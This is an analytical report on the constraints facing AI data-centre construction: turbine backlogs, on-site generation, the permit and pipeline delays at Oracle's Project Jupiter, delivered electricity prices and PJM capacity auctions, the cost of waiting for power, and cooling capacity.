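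SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has a contract with GE Vernova for slightly less than 8 GW of turbines at one site in Ohio. Shipments should pick up in 2028 and 2029, earlier than any delivery slot now on sale, so an analyst who applied the delivery times quoted to new buyers would overestimate SoftBank's wait. Using the wait for turbines delivered this year to predict a new buyer's wait would give too low an estimate, because the owners of those turbines ordered when the factory had more room.

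The ledger should record when the developer reserved a slot, when it placed a firm order and which year the slot is for. If a developer has only said it will use gas turbines, the ledger should list the wait a new buyer would face.

Reservations also inflate what the press calls a backlog. Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025) put GE Vernova's turbine backlog at 62 GW, of which 29 GW was on order and 33 GW was reserved. A customer whose project fails might give up its reservation, depending on the deposit. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the value of SoftBank's contract, so withdrawing would be expensive unless the terms allow a refund.

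### Why a backlog grows

GE Vernova's gas orders and reservations more than doubled in 15 months. They rose from 55 GW to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 and to 83 GW in the fourth, then to 100 GW and 116 GW in the first two quarters of 2026. At the end of September 2026 they were 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026).

It is tempting to read this as a measure of demand, but a backlog also grows when a factory slows down:

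**Closing backlog = opening backlog + new orders − shipments − cancellations**

Suppose a manufacturer starts the year with a backlog of 60 GW, after shipping 20 GW the previous year. At that rate it has three years of work. The table shows three ways the backlog could reach 70 GW by the end of the year, assuming no cancellations.

| What happened | New orders | Shipments | Closing backlog | Backlog ÷ annual shipments |
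|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rose | 30 GW | 20 GW | 70 GW | 3.5 years |
| Production fell | 20 GW | 10 GW | 70 GW | 7 years |
| Both demand and production rose | 50 GW | 40 GW | 70 GW | 1.75 years |

A new buyer's prospects differ from row to row, even though the backlog is the same in each. In the last row, the wait gets shorter even though the backlog has grown. An analyst can't use prices to tell the first two rows apart, since either more demand or less production can raise them. The analyst needs shipments in gigawatts, because a backlog in dollars also grows when prices rise. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10% to 20% more than comparable ones did at the end of 2025.

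The company's targets give a rough idea of its shipments. It aimed to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, and at first expected to sign contracts for at least 13 GW in the fourth quarter. Adding that to the 122 GW already under contract would give 135 GW, so it seems to have expected to ship about 5 GW in the quarter, or 20 GW a year. This is only an inference from two minimum targets, and it would be wrong if the 13 GW included reservations that customers were converting into orders.

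The 122 GW would take about six years to build at 20 GW a year, or about four at the 30 GW a year that GE Vernova plans to reach by 2030. The company now expects 15 to 20 GW of contracts in the fourth quarter, three or four times its apparent shipments. Since it is also expanding its factories, the growth in its backlog seems to come from higher demand. Utilities and other customers buy the same turbines, so not all of that demand comes from data centres.

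Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, says that having 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027 would mean the company was effectively sold out through 2032. That is five years of production at 30 GW a year, a rate that depends on the expansion succeeding. If production stayed at 20 GW a year, the same contracts would take until the middle of 2035 to fulfil. About 80% of the equipment needed for the expansion should be in place by the end of 2027, but new machines typically take another six to 12 months to reach their planned output.

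### Generating power on site

Developers that can't wait for a grid connection can build their own supply. Gas turbines burn fuel to spin a generator. Gas engines do the same with pistons and are usually smaller. The 620 engines with a permit at Stargate Frontier average about 4 MW each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Batteries only store electricity, so they can cover a short curtailment but can't replace the grid. Running a 100 MW site on batteries for four hours uses 400 MWh, and the site then needs another source of electricity to recharge them.

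A site without grid backup also needs spare machines. Five 20 MW turbines can meet 100 MW of demand, but the owner might install seven, or 140 MW, so that the site can keep running with one under maintenance and another broken. With 4 MW engines, the site could install 28, or 112 MW, and still meet demand with any three out of service. An analyst should therefore find out how many generators are spares before using their capacity to estimate facility power.

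Cleanview counts about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas generation for Texas data centres. That is more than GE Vernova seems to build in a year for all its customers, though the count includes engines as well as turbines. Besides generators and an air permit, each project needs a gas supply, usually a pipeline, that can deliver enough fuel every hour. Large generators also need transformers and breakers, so projects that avoid the grid queue still have to wait for electrical equipment.

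On-site power makes connection lead time a poor guide to when computers can start. Suppose a developer completes its grid application in January 2026, starts its own turbines in January 2028 and gets a grid connection in January 2031. The connection lead time is 60 months, but the site has power after 24. If the developer instead withdraws its application once the turbines are running, the queue will get shorter even though the grid has connected no one. A developer that waits until then to apply for backup power will make the queue longer, although its data centre is already running.

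The DataOne campus in Vineland is to run mostly on fuel cells, and grid records would cover less than 2% of its planned supply. The ledger therefore needs separate dates for when a site first receives power from any source and when it first receives power from the grid.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the New Mexico campus where Oracle replaced two planned turbine plants with fuel cells. Its public schedule called for construction to start in late 2025 and operations to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. To meet it, the developers needed an air permit before they could build the power plants and a new pipeline before they could run them. The pipeline needed federal approval and a route across state land.

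The first obstacle was the air permit. Under federal rules, a new plant of this kind faces a stricter review if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The developers split the generation into an East and a West plant and asked for annual nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons for one and 249.97 tons for the other, almost 500 tons in total.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the state's environment department wrote in December 2025 that the East plant could emit up to 521 tons and the West plant up to 388 tons. To stay within its limit, the East plant would have had to emit less than half of its maximum. The department considered both limits too close to the threshold to enforce.

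In March, after receiving about 7,155 comments, it postponed its decision from 22 April to 21 July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April. In its announcement that day, Oracle (2026) promised up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells and a cut of about 92% in nitrogen oxides. That cut is consistent with the new application, which set a target of about 37 tons a year.

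Fuel cells made the permit easier to obtain but still needed the gas pipeline. The pipeline's planned capacity of 400,000 dekatherms a day is equivalent to about 4.9 GW. The fuel cells would have to convert half of that energy into electricity to produce 2.45 GW, so the pipeline would have little spare capacity, and a partial gas supply would reduce output.

A contract signed in September 2025 required the pipeline to enter service by 15 August 2026. Its developer, Transwestern, asked FERC for expedited approval in January. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land in March, and in April FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the project.

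Transwestern missed the deadline to fix this, and on 15 May FERC began a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoided state land. Transwestern then swore in its filings that no viable alternative existed. In July the state land commissioner refused again, citing environmental risks and minimal revenue (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

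*Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the pipeline's expected date, a slip of five and a half months. Three months before the contract date, it was already impossible to meet. The new date may also be optimistic, since the state's attorney general told FERC in October that the agency's review was inadequate.

By late September, Oracle had sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Such a notice invokes a clause that can excuse a company from its obligations when events outside its control interfere. This gives Oracle a reason to blame outside events, but the notice is also good evidence that Oracle no longer regarded the delay as minor.

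The table compares the public records with the dates the companies were giving.

| Date | Public record | What it revealed | Companies' date at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | State letters on the turbine applications | The emissions limits were unenforceable | Operations in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 23 March 2026 | State permit schedule | The permit decision would come at least three months late | Operations in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
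| 15 May 2026 | FERC's decision to hold a full review | The pipeline would miss its contractual date | Pipeline in service on 15 August 2026 |
| 24 September 2026 | Press report of the force majeure notice | Oracle was invoking the energy delays under its contract | Delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |
| 3 November 2026 | Joint motion to cancel the permit hearing | A permit in 2026 had become unlikely | Delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |

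Information about the pipeline was available in FERC's filings more than four months before the force majeure notice became public. On 10 June, less than a month after FERC's decision, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. The new pipeline date would technically still allow that, but it would leave at most five months to bring gas to the site, start the fuel cells and test the computers.

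KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that when reporters toured the campus in October, its buildings were nearly complete but had no power. Construction of the power plant had not begun because it was waiting for the air permit. An Oracle executive estimated that the campus would need 7,000 fuel cells, or about 0.35 MW each.

That same week Oracle redesigned the plant to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, from about 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The day before, an environmental group had asked the hearing officer to dismiss the application because new modelling the state had requested showed higher pollutant concentrations. The redesign may make the plant cleaner, but it also gave the state more to review. On 22 October the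 department's lawyers called the application "not ready for primetime".

On 3 November the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing due to start on 7 December. The department had no estimate of when its review would finish, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Governor-elect Deb Haaland has said she will sign an order on her first day in office to pause large data-centre development. In mid-November Oracle said the permit was still under review, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

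Bloomberg reported in October that Oracle might bring gas to its New Mexico site by truck instead of by pipeline. Oracle already runs a data centre near Salt Lake City on trucked gas, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. The New Mexico site would still need an air permit, so the permit date is now more important to watch than the pipeline date.

A federal law signed on 3 December 2026 could help the pipeline but probably not the air permit. It requires federal agencies to complete environmental assessments, the shorter type of review, within one year and full impact statements within two, according to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. It also makes it harder for courts to halt a project over errors in its environmental or historic preservation review. These provisions apply to federal approvals, but the air permit is before a state agency.

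Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that first power would come in 2029. Bloomberg has since reported on the trucked gas, which could bring that date forward. But Oracle's target of the first half of 2027 looks very unlikely, because the power plant has no permit and no construction is under way there.

### What to record

Five indicators cover most of these dependencies. Each entry needs the date of the observation, since all five can change within a quarter.

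| Indicator | What to record | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted lead time | The equipment and its rating, and whether the buyer is new or holds a slot | In December 2026, GE Vernova was selling turbine slots for 2030 to 2032 |
| Order-to-shipment ratio | New orders and shipments in GW over the same period, with reservations separate | Roughly 3 to 4 for GE Vernova's gas business in the fourth quarter of 2026, including reservations and using inferred shipments |
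| Deposit terms | The share paid so far and how much the buyer would lose by withdrawing | SoftBank had paid more than half the value of its contract by December 2026 |
| Air-permit status | Dates of the application, completeness ruling, draft permit, hearing and final permit, and any redesign | Project Jupiter's permit was still under review in mid-November 2026 |
| Pipeline in-service date | The first contractual date, the current date and the approvals still missing | Project Jupiter's pipeline had moved from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

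## The price of delivered power

Oracle's use of trucked gas, at about four times the pipeline price, suggests that some companies will pay a great deal to get power sooner. Published electricity prices are a poor guide to how much, because most are averages across customers who connected years ago and none includes the cost of waiting. An analyst needs to know both what a site pays for electricity and what its owner would pay to get it earlier.

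### What is on the bill

Delivered power price is everything an operator pays for electricity at a site, divided by the megawatt-hours the site uses. A large grid customer's bill can include:

- **Energy**, the electricity itself, priced per MWh.
- **Generating capacity**, which pays power plants to be available when demand is highest.
- **Transmission**, for the high-voltage grid.
- **Distribution**, for the local, lower-voltage grid. A site connected directly to the transmission grid may pay little or none of this.
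- **Riders**, surcharges that recover specific costs such as a new power plant, along with taxes.
- **Losses**, the electricity that turns into heat in the lines before it reaches the meter.
- **Minimum-bill payments**, which top up the bill when a customer uses less than it contracted for.

Utilities usually charge for capacity, and often for the wires, by the megawatt of demand. Spreading those demand charges over the energy used gives a price per MWh:

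**Delivered power price = energy price × (1 + losses) + demand charges per MW-day ÷ (24 × load factor) + riders and taxes + minimum-bill payments ÷ MWh used**

If the site has its own generators, their capital, fuel and maintenance costs belong in the total, and their output belongs in the megawatt-hours.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical data centre with a contract for 100 MW. Energy costs $40 per MWh before losses of 3%, generating capacity costs $300 per MW-day, and transmission and distribution together cost $180 per MW-day. All results are in dollars per MWh.

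| Part of the bill | Steady 100 MW | Peak of 100 MW, load factor of 60% | Steady 30 MW while filling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, with losses | 41.20 | 41.20 | 41.20 |
| Generating capacity | 12.50 | 20.83 | 12.50 |
| Transmission and distribution | 7.50 | 12.50 | 7.50 |
| Riders and taxes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimum-bill payments | 0 | 0 | 26.25 |
| **Delivered power price** | **65.20** | **78.53** | **91.45** |

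At full load, each megawatt of demand uses 24 MWh a day, so a capacity charge of $300 per megawatt per day adds $12.50 to each MWh. At a load factor of 60%, it uses only 14.4 MWh and the same charge adds $20.83, which is $8.33 more per MWh with no change in the grid. If a utility bases the charge on a customer's demand during grid peaks, a data centre that can cut its power use in those hours would pay less than this calculation gives.

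The last column uses the minimum payments in GS-5, Dominion Energy's tariff for customers of 25 MW or more in Virginia. The state's regulator approved it in November 2025, and it is due to take effect in early 2027. According to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, customers sign a 14-year contract and can take up to four years to ramp up. During that time they pay for at least 60% of their contracted generating capacity and 85% of their transmission and distribution capacity. A 100 MW customer that draws 30 MW therefore pays for 60 MW of generating capacity and 85 MW of transmission and distribution capacity.

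Data-centre operators had proposed minimums of 50% and 75%, which in this example would reduce the top-up from $26.25 to $19.58 per MWh. Under either version, electricity is expensive at a half-empty site. Someone who saw only the $91.45 figure might mistake the site's shortage of chips for a shortage of power.

Riders can also be a large part of a bill. Dominion's base rates were effectively frozen for years, so it recovered much of its investment through riders, which made up about 24% of a typical household bill by 2020. Most of the increase in bills came from riders, so tracking only base rates would have understated it.

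### Wholesale prices and industrial averages

Wholesale energy costs $40 per MWh in all three columns of the table, while the delivered price ranges from $65 to $91. A wholesale price also applies to a particular place and hour. It can be low at a power plant in the countryside and much higher near a city that transmission lines can't fully supply.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes average retail electricity prices that cover the whole bill, including generation, transmission, distribution, taxes and fees. It calculates them by dividing utilities' revenue by the amount of electricity they sell, rather than collecting the tariffs themselves. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) put the average industrial price at $96.40 per MWh in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier. The commercial average was $144.70 per MWh, up 4.3%.

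The industrial average mostly reflects factory prices, because EIA counts data centres as commercial customers. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that annual commercial sales in the state grew by nearly 30 million MWh between 2019 and 2025, equivalent to an extra 3.4 GW running all year. But the commercial average also includes shops and offices, which each use far less power and need more of the local grid to deliver it. A large data centre's price may be very different from both averages.

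National figures also hide large differences between states. In 2024 the average industrial price was $78.70 per MWh in Pennsylvania and $181.90 in Massachusetts, according to EIA's *2024 Total Electric Industry- Average Retail Price (cents/kWh)*. Even a state average includes customers on older, often cheaper terms, so a developer choosing a site now needs to calculate its price from the tariff for new large loads, including minimum payments, at the load factor it expects.

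### PJM's capped capacity price

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington DC, buys most of its generating capacity at auction. It pays for unforced capacity, which is a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably it performs when the grid is most strained. The latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year from June 2028 to May 2029. The table combines results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with PJM's estimates of what prices would have been without a cap.

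| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap | Shortfall against PJM's reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap simulation | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap simulation | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 6,516 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 6,831 MW |

The capacity price now in force, for 2026/27, is $329.17 per MW-day. That is about $300 more than two years earlier, which adds $12.51 per MWh for a customer at full load and $20.85 at a load factor of 60%. These additions are approximate because PJM aims to buy about 0.94 MW of unforced capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so a capacity price of $325 comes to roughly $300 per MW-day of demand.

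The blogger mestes points out in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS* that utilities have considerable latitude in dividing wholesale costs between households, businesses and industry, subject to review by state regulators. A data centre's capacity charge could therefore be well above or below the auction price.

In PJM's last auction the price fell by 2.5% while the shortfall grew by 5%. The price fell because the cap was recalculated, not because supply was more plentiful. PJM's simulated price without a cap rose by almost 5%, and in the ComEd zone around Chicago it reached $776.69. Anyone tracking only the official price would have wrongly concluded that conditions had eased slightly.

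Removing the cap would not have ended the shortage in that auction. In PJM's simulation, payments to generators rise by $13.3 billion but the auction secures only 77 MW more, because generators had offered little additional capacity. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year, which leaves little time to build a power plant. The simulation reuses the offers generators made with the cap in place, so it can't show how much investment a higher price would attract over a longer period. PJM (2026) acknowledges that the cap and floor, which it agreed for four auctions, don't solve the underlying imbalance between supply and demand.

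PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the latest capacity auction to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over four auctions, it put their share at nearly half of $63.6 billion. These amounts estimate how much data-centre demand added to everyone's capacity charges. They are evidence of pressure on the region's supply, but they don't show the price any data centre pays.

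### Why a flat price can coexist with a shortage

Regulators generally set a utility's tariffs to recover its costs. If more customers want power at that price than the grid can serve, they wait, because the price doesn't rise to reduce demand as it would in an ordinary market. Economists call this rationing by waiting.

Suppose a utility can connect 100 MW of new data centres a year and charges them $70 per MWh. If developers start asking for 300 MW a year, the queue grows by 200 MW a year. After three years, a new applicant waits six years longer than before, yet the tariff may still be $70. A developer willing to pay $200 waits behind one that would drop out at $80, because the utility cannot sell it an earlier place.

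Tariff records would not have shown the problems in Loughton or Dublin. Reports on Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton described a late grid connection, not expensive electricity, and developers in Dublin couldn't join the connection queue. Latitude Media (2026) similarly argues that US projects have financing but are delayed by permits, connection queues and equipment.

### What an idle month costs

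The cost of waiting comes mainly from idle computers. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of IT power requires about $26 billion of servers and networking equipment, plus $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. If the owner writes off the servers and networking equipment evenly over five years, each idle month costs about $433 million.

Running the same 1 GW at full load for a year, with a PUE of 1.2, takes 10.5 million MWh. At $70 per MWh, this electricity costs about $736 million, the same as leaving the capacity idle for 1.7 months. At August's average industrial price of $96.40 per MWh, it costs about $1.01 billion, equal to the cost of 2.3 idle months.

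Dividing the cost of an idle month by five years of electricity use gives $8.24 per MWh. Ignoring interest, the owner could pay up to this much extra for five years to start one month sooner. Suppose one region offers power at $70 per MWh after 24 months and another at $110 after six. The 18 months saved are worth about $148 per MWh, far more than the $40 difference in price.

The calculation assumes that the owner already has the chips and can't use them elsewhere. That may be true of a company with racks in a warehouse, but a company that can install them at another site or postpone the order loses much less. Postponing might also get it better chips for the same money. The loss also depends on the write-off period. If the hardware stays useful for seven years, an idle month costs only $310 million.

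Other omissions understate the cost of delay. Interest at 7% on the full $38 billion would add about $220 million a month, and writing off the building over 20 years would add $50 million a month. The owner also loses any profit it would have made above the cost of the hardware, and it may owe minimum payments for power it can't yet use. The electricity bill is calculated at full load all year. If the site averaged 70% load, it would use 30% less electricity, but each idle month would still cost the same.

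### What buyers pay for earlier power

Tariffs don't adjust to scarcity, so what buyers pay to avoid the wait is better evidence. On-site power is the most direct case, and the extra cost of Oracle's trucked gas can be roughly estimated. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at a small gas-turbine plant at about $11.60 per MWh for each extra dollar per million British thermal units (a standard measure of gas). If pipeline gas cost $4, trucked gas at four times the price would cost $16 and add about $139 per MWh.

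For 1 GW of IT power, the premium for trucked gas would be about $1.5 billion a year, compared with $5.2 billion for a year of idle hardware. Trucked gas could therefore make sense as a temporary measure even at four times the normal price. The premium should be measured against the full delivered price of grid power in the same place and include the cost of spare generators. Its duration should also be stated, because paying $139 extra for one year costs far less than paying it for 20.

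Land prices give a second measure of what buyers pay for power. If two similar plots differ only in their access to power, the difference in price is what buyers pay for the connection. Ordinary land is too cheap to affect buyers' decisions much. Newkirk and colleagues found that even for solar sites that need thousands of acres, land would have to cost six times as much to match the cost of maintaining the batteries.

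Suppose a plot that can get 100 MW next year sells for $50 million more than a neighbouring plot that would wait three years. The buyer pays $500,000 per MW to save 24 months, or about $21,000 per MW for each month. Leaving chips idle for a month costs about $361,000 per MW of facility power, so a buyer with chips waiting would pay far more. A premium this low suggests that either few buyers have chips waiting or they doubt the promised connection date. The comparison requires the price from a completed sale and a record of whether the connection is firm.

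Ofgem's proposed fee for British data centres is £237,500 to £712,500 per MW. At $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly the cost of leaving the hardware idle for one to two and a half months. The fee would probably deter a speculator holding places in the grid connection queue for ten sites, but not a company that expected to fill its building with chips. If most developers paid it and stayed in the queue, that would be better evidence of demand than the queue's current size.

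Rents show what tenants pay for space that already has power. Landlords usually quote them in dollars per kilowatt of IT power per month, with electricity charged separately. Epoch AI's construction cost figure of $12 billion per GW is equivalent to $12,000 per kilowatt. A landlord could recover that over 20 years at 7% interest by charging about $94 per kilowatt per month, before running costs and profit. If rents on new leases rise well above that level while construction costs stay the same, tenants are probably paying for scarcity.

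Rents could rise a long way before tenants refused to pay them, because a kilowatt of idle hardware costs $433 a month. Paying double the $94 monthly rent would add $5,640 per kilowatt over a five-year lease, so a tenant with chips in storage would save money if the higher rent spared it more than about 13 months of waiting. Average rents across all tenants change slowly because many leases last for years, so an analyst should use only newly signed leases of a similar size.

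Vacancy is the share of completed, powered space that has no tenant. A low rate combined with rising rents is good evidence of a shortage, but the rate alone can mislead. Tenants often lease large buildings before they are finished, so those buildings never count as vacant, and the rate doesn't show how many other customers wanted them. A city might also have 50 MW vacant in blocks of 1 MW, which is no use to a company that needs 50 MW in one place. Some vacant halls may also lack the cooling that dense AI racks need. The record should therefore give the largest available block and the power per rack as well as the vacancy rate.

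### Putting a price on speed

Newkirk and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built a model that combines the cost of energy with the cost of waiting for it. They compared four ways of powering an AI data centre at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- A grid connection at the average industrial price.
- An off-grid gas-turbine plant with diesel backup.
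- Off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC).
- Off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC) throughout the site.

The main comparison is for 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which are older than the GB200 and GB300, running a steady training workload. The model calculates the site's hourly power use from the local weather, then finds the cheapest version of each off-grid system that can supply the whole load in at least 99% of hours. Peak demand at a typical site is about 131 MW.

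Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current. The DC design avoids converting power to alternating current and back, so the site needs less equipment and loses less energy. On average, its power costs 18% less than the AC design's, a saving of about $90 per MWh. In the Permian Basin of west Texas, power costs $270 per MWh with the DC design and $330 with the AC design.

These systems are expensive because they have to keep supplying power through the longest cloudy spell of the year. A site in western Colorado and one in northern California receive almost the same annual sunlight, but the DC system costs $210 per MWh in Colorado and $610 in California, where the worst five days are much darker. A grid connection is generally the cheapest of the four before the model accounts for any delay.

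The speed-adjusted cost adds the value of computing lost while the power supply is under construction:

**Speed-adjusted cost = (construction costs + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ energy delivered**

The model discounts each quantity, including the energy in the denominator, at 7% a year and adds it up over about 27 years. The value of computing lost in each year of waiting is the number of idle hours multiplied by the number of GPUs and the rental price per GPU-hour. At the study's main assumption of $2.40 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year means about $2.1 billion in lost computing.

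For a site that draws a steady 100 MW over 25 years, a year's delay costs roughly $200 per MWh. Power from the Permian DC system costs $215 per MWh more than grid power in Houston, which the study prices at $55 per MWh, so getting power about a year sooner would justify the extra cost. The study puts build times at 24 months for solar and 48 months for gas, and the wait for grid power at 30 to 60 months, depending on the state.

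With these delays included, off-grid DC solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. If a gas plant takes only 36 months, solar's share falls to just over 55%, while gas is cheapest in 35% of locations and the grid in 9%. These are shares of locations and don't predict what proportion of data centres would choose solar, because developers also want fibre links, workers and customers nearby.

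### Testing the assumptions

At the median location, the break-even value is $1.61 per GPU-hour, above which DC solar is cheaper than the grid. The break-even is under $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in some cloudy ones. The assumed value of $2.40 is well above the median, but it is a rental price rather than a profit.

An owner that hasn't bought its chips yet can postpone that expense along with the revenue. Using Epoch AI's hardware cost and the study's figure of about 1.06 kW per GPU, the hardware costs around $0.63 per GPU-hour over five years. Electricity at $70 per MWh adds $0.09. Subtracting both from the $2.40 of revenue leaves $1.68, so solar would beat the grid in only slightly more than half of locations. Staff, interest and unrented hours would reduce the $1.68 further.

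An owner with chips already in storage has paid for them, so it should subtract only the running costs it avoids from lost revenue. Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is probably a minimum for companies training the most advanced models, since they could rent out their chips but choose not to. For 1 GW of H100s, that price implies about $1.65 billion of lost revenue a month, nearly four times the $433 million write-off, so the value of getting power sooner depends heavily on who owns the chips.

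The study's assumption about queue length is weaker. Comparable data for data centres don't exist, so the study uses regional median waits from 2018 to 2023 for power plants that applied to connect to the grid. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that the two processes may differ. The waits could be too long for a site near a substation with spare capacity and too short for Northern Virginia. If the real wait were three years instead of five, solar's head start would shrink from 36 months to 12, and its value from roughly $600 to $200 per MWh.

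The result also depends on solar being ready in 24 months. The model assumes that developers can acquire land without delay, although every 1,000 MW of panels needs about 4,170 acres (6.5 square miles). Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems isn't yet on the market. If these problems delayed solar by a year in a state where a grid connection takes three years, both would be ready at the same time, and the grid would usually be the better choice because it is cheaper.

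Some of the study's omissions favour the grid. It leaves out the cost of new substations and lines that a large load may require, so its grid prices are a lower limit. It also assumes that off-grid systems never connect to the grid. In practice, a developer can start on its own power and connect later, as was planned for OpenAI's Abilene campus, and would then need expensive off-grid power for only a few years.

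The study doesn't model gas engines or fuel cells, the technologies that developers chose for Stargate Frontier, Vineland and Project Jupiter. Cutting a year from the gas timetable lowers solar's share by 30 percentage points, so a fast gas option could change the results again. The evidence that solar is the best choice is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a year's delay can outweigh a large difference in the price of electricity.

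## Cooling capacity

Paying extra for early power is worthwhile only if the site can also remove the heat. On the hypothetical campus with 60 MW energised, a cooling limit of 40 MW left 12 MW of the grid connection idle. An analyst can spot such a shortage only by knowing how much heat a site can remove in its worst weather, and whether it can remove that heat from the racks the owner plans to install.

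### From the rack to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, server fans draw cool air over the chips, and air handlers (large fans with coils of cold water) cool the warmed air. Air carries little heat for its volume, so a GB300 rack drawing 142 kW would need about 12 cubic metres of air per second if the air warmed by 10°C. Water warming by the same amount could remove the heat at 3.4 litres per second.

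These racks therefore need liquid cooling. According to Roland Berger's *Power not GPUs is the limiting factor for AI data centers*, modern AI racks already contain the cold plates that cool the chips and the manifolds that distribute the coolant. The building needs coolant distribution units, the pipes on both sides of these units, air handlers for the remaining tenth of the heat, and outdoor equipment to release all the heat.

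Trane's *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) describes a unit that can transfer 1,350 kW of heat. A GB300 rack passes about 128 kW to its coolant, so one unit can serve ten racks. The 281 racks that the hypothetical campus can cool would need at least 29 units, plus spares.

Outdoors, there are several ways to release the heat:

- **Dry coolers** pass hot water through finned coils and blow outside air over them. They use little electricity and no water, but they can't cool the water below the temperature of the air.
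- **Evaporative towers** let some of the water evaporate, which can cool the rest below the air temperature, especially in dry climates.
- **Chillers** can make cold water in any weather, but their compressors use a lot of electricity.

The choice between chillers and dry coolers depends on how warm the coolant can be. Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*, which relays a CNBC report from June 2026, mentions new servers that accept coolant at up to 45°C. Where the air peaks at 38°C, dry coolers could supply such servers without chillers. The air handlers that remove the heat racks release into the hall would still need colder water, so many sites would keep some chillers.

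### Capacity on the hottest day

A cooling rating means little without the outdoor temperature it is based on. Engineers size the equipment for a "design day", a day with an outdoor temperature that the site should rarely exceed.

Suppose water enters a set of dry coolers at 50°C, and they can remove 60 MW of heat when the air is at 30°C. The heat they remove is roughly proportional to the difference between the water and air temperatures. When the air reaches 40°C, the difference halves and so does the capacity, to 30 MW. If the servers could tolerate warmer coolant and the water came in at 55°C, the same coolers could remove 45 MW with the air at 40°C.

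Cooling also uses electricity that could otherwise power computers. If hot weather raised the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.2 to 1.3, a site with 60 MW energised could run 46 MW of computers instead of 50 MW. The owner would have to switch off about 27 GB300 racks even if the chillers were keeping up. The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026) points out that data centres need the most power when the grid has the least spare capacity. The utility might therefore curtail the site on the same hot afternoon if its connection is non-firm.

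Press reports often exaggerate cooling's share of electricity use. Patria.cz puts it at about 40% of a data centre's consumption, which would require a PUE of at least 1.67. Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025. The 40% figure may be accurate for some older data centres, but it is too high for an efficient AI site.

The most direct indicator of a heat problem is how much IT power the owner has to forgo in hot weather, and for how long. If a 50 MW site loses 10 MW for 60 hours a year, it loses 600 MWh, or 0.14% of its potential annual output. That is negligible over a year, but a fifth of the computers are unavailable during those 60 hours. The record should therefore include the largest cut in power as well as the annual total.

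### Heat per rack

An air-cooled hall can have spare cooling capacity and still be unable to run liquid-cooled racks. Suppose a hall has 2,000 rack positions at 10 kW each and uses 12 MW of its 20 MW of cooling. The spare 8 MW equals the heat from 56 GB300 racks, but the hall can't run any of them without coolant pipes.

If the owner adds pipes and coolant distribution units, the existing chillers may be able to supply them. The 14 kW that each rack releases into the air would still be too much for a single rack position, so the owner would also have to improve the airflow or leave gaps between racks. Some coolant units need no pipework to the building because they release the heat into the hall, but then the air handlers have to remove all 142 kW.

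Retrofitting existing data centres is becoming more attractive as new sites wait for power. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that operators are struggling to fit AI equipment into buildings designed for earlier computers. Sonia Hingorany, a manager at Microsoft, urged them to consider retrofits and reclaim unused power and space before building more.

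A useful indicator is the share of halls ready for liquid cooling. It should be calculated by dividing the IT power of the positions that have working pipes, coolant units and outdoor cooling by the IT power of all the halls. *Not just Nvidia* (Jim, 2026) reports Bank of America's widely quoted forecast that liquid cooling will account for 70% of new AI data-centre installations by 2030, up from about 30% in September 2026. Those percentages cover only new installations, so they don't show how much existing space could take a GB300 rack.

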